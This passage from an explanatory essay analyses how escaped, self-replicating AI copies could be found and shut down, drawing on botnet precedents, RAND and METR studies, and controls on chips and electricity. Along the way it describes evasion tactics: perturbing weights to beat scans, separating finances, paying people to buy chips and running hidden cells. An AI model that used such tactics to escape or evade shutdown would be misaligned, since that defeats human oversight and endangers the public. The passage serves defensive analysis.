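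An escaped copy that needs rare chips can run only in places that have them, which narrows the search. Most of those places are data centres full of lawful customers whose servers are also busy day and night, so heavy use alone would not identify the copy. A developer whose model had escaped could ask cloud companies to scan their disks for its weights, as antivirus software scans for known viruses, but changing the weights slightly would defeat a simple scan. With an open-weight model, even a perfect scan would mostly find lawful users, because their files would be identical to the escaped copy's.

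Copying a terabyte to a new machine produces a lot of network traffic, but a running copy sends out little more than text. Its actions may be easier to spot than its traffic. Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents because of what they did on its servers, and a copy that supported itself by fraud would leave victims who complained. A copy that did no harm would be the hardest to find, but also the least urgent to find unless it was waiting for an opportunity.

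Payments probably leave the most useful trail. Server rent is due every month, and most cryptocurrencies record every transfer in a public ledger. In June 2021, the US government seized about $2.3 million in bitcoin from the ransom that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid hackers a month earlier. If several escaped copies paid their rent from one account, finding one copy could expose the others. An AI could keep its copies' finances separate, but then a copy that ran short of money would get no help from the rest.

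### What happens if the search misses some

Suppose investigators are looking for 1,000 copies and have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. They will probably miss about ten, and the chance that they find all 1,000 is about one in 23,000 (0.99^1000). Zhou and Freeman expect that a population of small models on household devices might take days to double. If it took three days, ten survivors would become 1,000 again in about 20 days.

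Investigators could eliminate the copies without finding them all at once. A population that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week, so a weekly search that finds and shuts down 90 per cent of the copies would roughly halve the population each week, reducing 1,000 copies to one in about ten weeks. If the search found only 75 per cent, the population would keep growing. Each search would be harder than the one before, because the surviving copies would tend to be the best hidden.

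The investigators would also need permission to act. Reid and colleagues point out that once agents have spread across many organisations' systems, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. An organisation might believe it had shut down its own agents while some kept running unsupervised. One compute provider might act on a phone call, while another might insist on a court order. A third might be in a country whose government refused to cooperate or wanted to keep a copy for itself.

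### What happened to two botnets

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Defenders have long fought human-run botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled remotely.

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, is a useful precedent because the computers it infected passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize. It appeared in September 2011 and, by the FBI's estimate, infected between 500,000 and a million computers. Early attempts to take it down failed. In June 2014, police from more than ten countries worked with security companies to cut the infected computers off from the criminals. Six weeks later, the number of infected computers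 had fallen by only 31 per cent, and a new version was already spreading. US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but could not arrest him.

Conficker, a program that began copying itself between Windows computers in November 2008, infected millions of them. Within months, a group of security companies and internet organisations had largely stopped its creators from sending it instructions, and the creators eventually abandoned it. But researchers at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected six years later.

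In both cases, defenders succeeded by cutting the infected machines off from the people controlling them. The machines that nobody cleaned up did much less harm once cut off, because the software on them couldn't make its own plans. The same approach should work on a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, in which many machines relied on a few others to run the model. It would not work if every machine had its own copy of the weights, because each copy could keep operating on its own. Zhou and Freeman add that an AI could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malicious software can't do.

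Defenders would also have an advantage they lacked against Conficker, because very few of the computers in an ordinary botnet could run Qwen3.5-122B. Conficker was well under a megabyte, while the model takes up 119 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times as much, and needs two powerful chips.

Smaller models could run on more hijacked devices, but slowly. In July 2025, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet that it said had infected more than ten million Android devices, including cheap television boxes. Anthropic's researchers needed 15 such boxes to run one model, so ten million could run about 670,000 copies. At the speed they measured, each copy would write about 34,000 fragments of text a day. A copy in a data centre writing 50 a second would produce that many in 11 minutes. Boxes in different homes would be slower still, because they would have to communicate over the internet,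 while the researchers' boxes shared a local network.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs was no security crisis, and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He has a good case about present models on such devices. The computer scientist Zhengxiong Li was more worried, because a worm that could improvise and didn't rely on any central service might be hard to contain. Both could be right, since a slow population of copies can still be hard to remove.

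### RAND's three global measures

If copies had spread across the world and were about to cause a catastrophe, governments might consider measures that affected almost everyone's computers. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

The most destructive way to shut down escaped copies would be to explode nuclear warheads in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground and might burn out electronics. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and buildings that house large computing facilities may offer good protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000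 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The pulses could also cut off the electricity and communications people needed to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading and working together, but would not remove any of them. Vermeer considers the most practical target to be the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers have headquarters in the United States, and the others are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, most name lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

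Stopping the companies that carry the internet's main traffic would be harder, because most of them are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything would be impossible in any reasonable time. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 places, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. An effective shutdown would seriously harm banks, emergency services and industry, and people would have to organise the AI's removal without using the internet.

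The remaining measure is to release other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and take up its computing power, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these are relatively more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But a program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself get out of control, and both kinds would have to break into other people's computers.

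Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, so preventing a crisis is especially important, and that countries should coordinate before one occurs. These conclusions apply to an extreme case, because Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no AI can yet do. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, while noting that they are probably critical to any overall strategy. Governments would try local measures first against a few dozen copies on rented servers.

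### Whether hidden clusters could survive

METR argued in its 2024 analysis of rogue replication that shutting down an AI population would be impractical once it was running on many hidden clusters of chips. Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the analysis, had already described in the LessWrong debate how an AI might set these up. It could pay people to buy gaming chips in shops or to start fake AI companies, then put the chips in data centres whose owners asked few questions or, if rules became very strict, in ordinary office buildings. If there were dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, finding one would not necessarily expose the others. Wijk pointed out that governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to eliminate, even with enormous resources.

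The comparison with insurgents is a persuasive argument that an escaped AI could survive, but it may overstate the AI's chances. People who believe in the insurgents' cause often shelter them. An AI would depend at first on people it paid, and a large reward might persuade some of them to inform on it.

Press coverage has tended to present the disagreement in its most extreme form. Ortutay quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, as saying that people could not shut down an AI that had moved to other hardware: "They can't unplug you". The hardware's owner could unplug it, but would first have to know it was there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says more precisely that a spreading population of copies would have no single off switch.

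John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the fear was "completely unrealistic" because the smartest models need massive data centres and very little hardware in the world could host them. But data centres are so large partly because they serve millions of people at once. One copy of a ten-terabyte model would fit on twenty rented servers. He also said the fear would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that such models could replicate on other systems. Palisade had shown models replicating this way four months earlier, though only with open-weight models.

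The more careful people on each side disagree less. Wijk and Richard Ngo both expected escaped AIs to have far less compute than AI companies, which could use theirs to run better AIs to search for the escaped ones. A hidden population might last for years, but it would probably stay small. The danger it posed would depend on how capable its members were. Forty instances with roughly human abilities would resemble a criminal gang, but forty that were far more intelligent than any person might be dangerous even with few chips.

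The players in the Washington scenario exercise faced the second kind of AI. The exercise drew on *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of very rapid AI progress. The players unplugged the world's servers but still judged that they had lost. They largely agreed that the superintelligence they had missed would probably find some way back to power, through persuasion, hacking or something they hadn't thought of. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them fight it.

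An exercise like this can reveal mistakes in a plan, such as shutting down the very tools needed for a search. It can also show how people with government experience might react under pressure. It can't show how likely an AI is to stay hidden or regain power, because the players decided those outcomes by discussion and the scenario had given the AI extraordinary abilities.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes another exercise, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape how countries responded. The week's delay was scripted, but a comparable delay occurred in a real incident. OpenAI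 realised in July 2026 that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

### Which controls on chips and electricity exist

A search would be easier if governments already knew where the chips were. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that they track compute as part of sharing information about loss-of-control risks. Most existing measures have other purposes, such as stopping smugglers or protecting the electricity grid.

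A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software for such checks, which customers can choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks for advanced chips that American companies export.

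Location checks show where a chip is, but not who is using it. An escaped copy on a rented server in Virginia would pass, because the chip would be where its owner said it was. The checks would help more against hidden clusters, because investigators could look into any chip that stopped reporting or responded from an unexpected country.

Registers of large clusters have a similar weakness, because they cover only sites far bigger than one copy needs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at a precision commonly used for training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year, but not which models they run.

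Electricity companies can already disconnect customers, and some have special powers over large computing sites. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that use 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. Québec's public utility can require businesses that use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency computing to cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak, at two hours' notice and for up to 300 hours a year.

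| Control | What exists | Smallest cluster it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Optional software from Nvidia | One chip, if the owner installs the software |
| Register of large clusters | The US requirement ended in January 2025; the EU collects energy reports | About 390 H100s in the EU |
| Power cut-offs | Grid-emergency rules in Texas; limits on cryptocurrency computing in Québec | About 59,000 H100s in Texas; about 40 in Québec |

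A trillion-parameter model needs sixteen H100s, which is below every threshold in the table except the one for location checks. Even the 160 H100s needed for the ten-terabyte model would not appear in the EU's reports if nothing else were in the building. Lowering the thresholds far enough to catch a single copy would mean registering thousands of ordinary businesses. A register is better suited to finding an AI that was trying to grow, because training a successor or running tens of thousands of instances would require much larger clusters.

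Cutting the power also requires investigators to know which building the copy is in. Once they know that, they could usually ask the compute provider to stop one server, without affecting other customers or having to disable the building's backup generators. A power cut would be most useful if the provider refused to help, or if the AI had bought the chips and housed them in its own building. It would be almost useless against television boxes, because each one uses only a few watts and shares a home's electricity supply.
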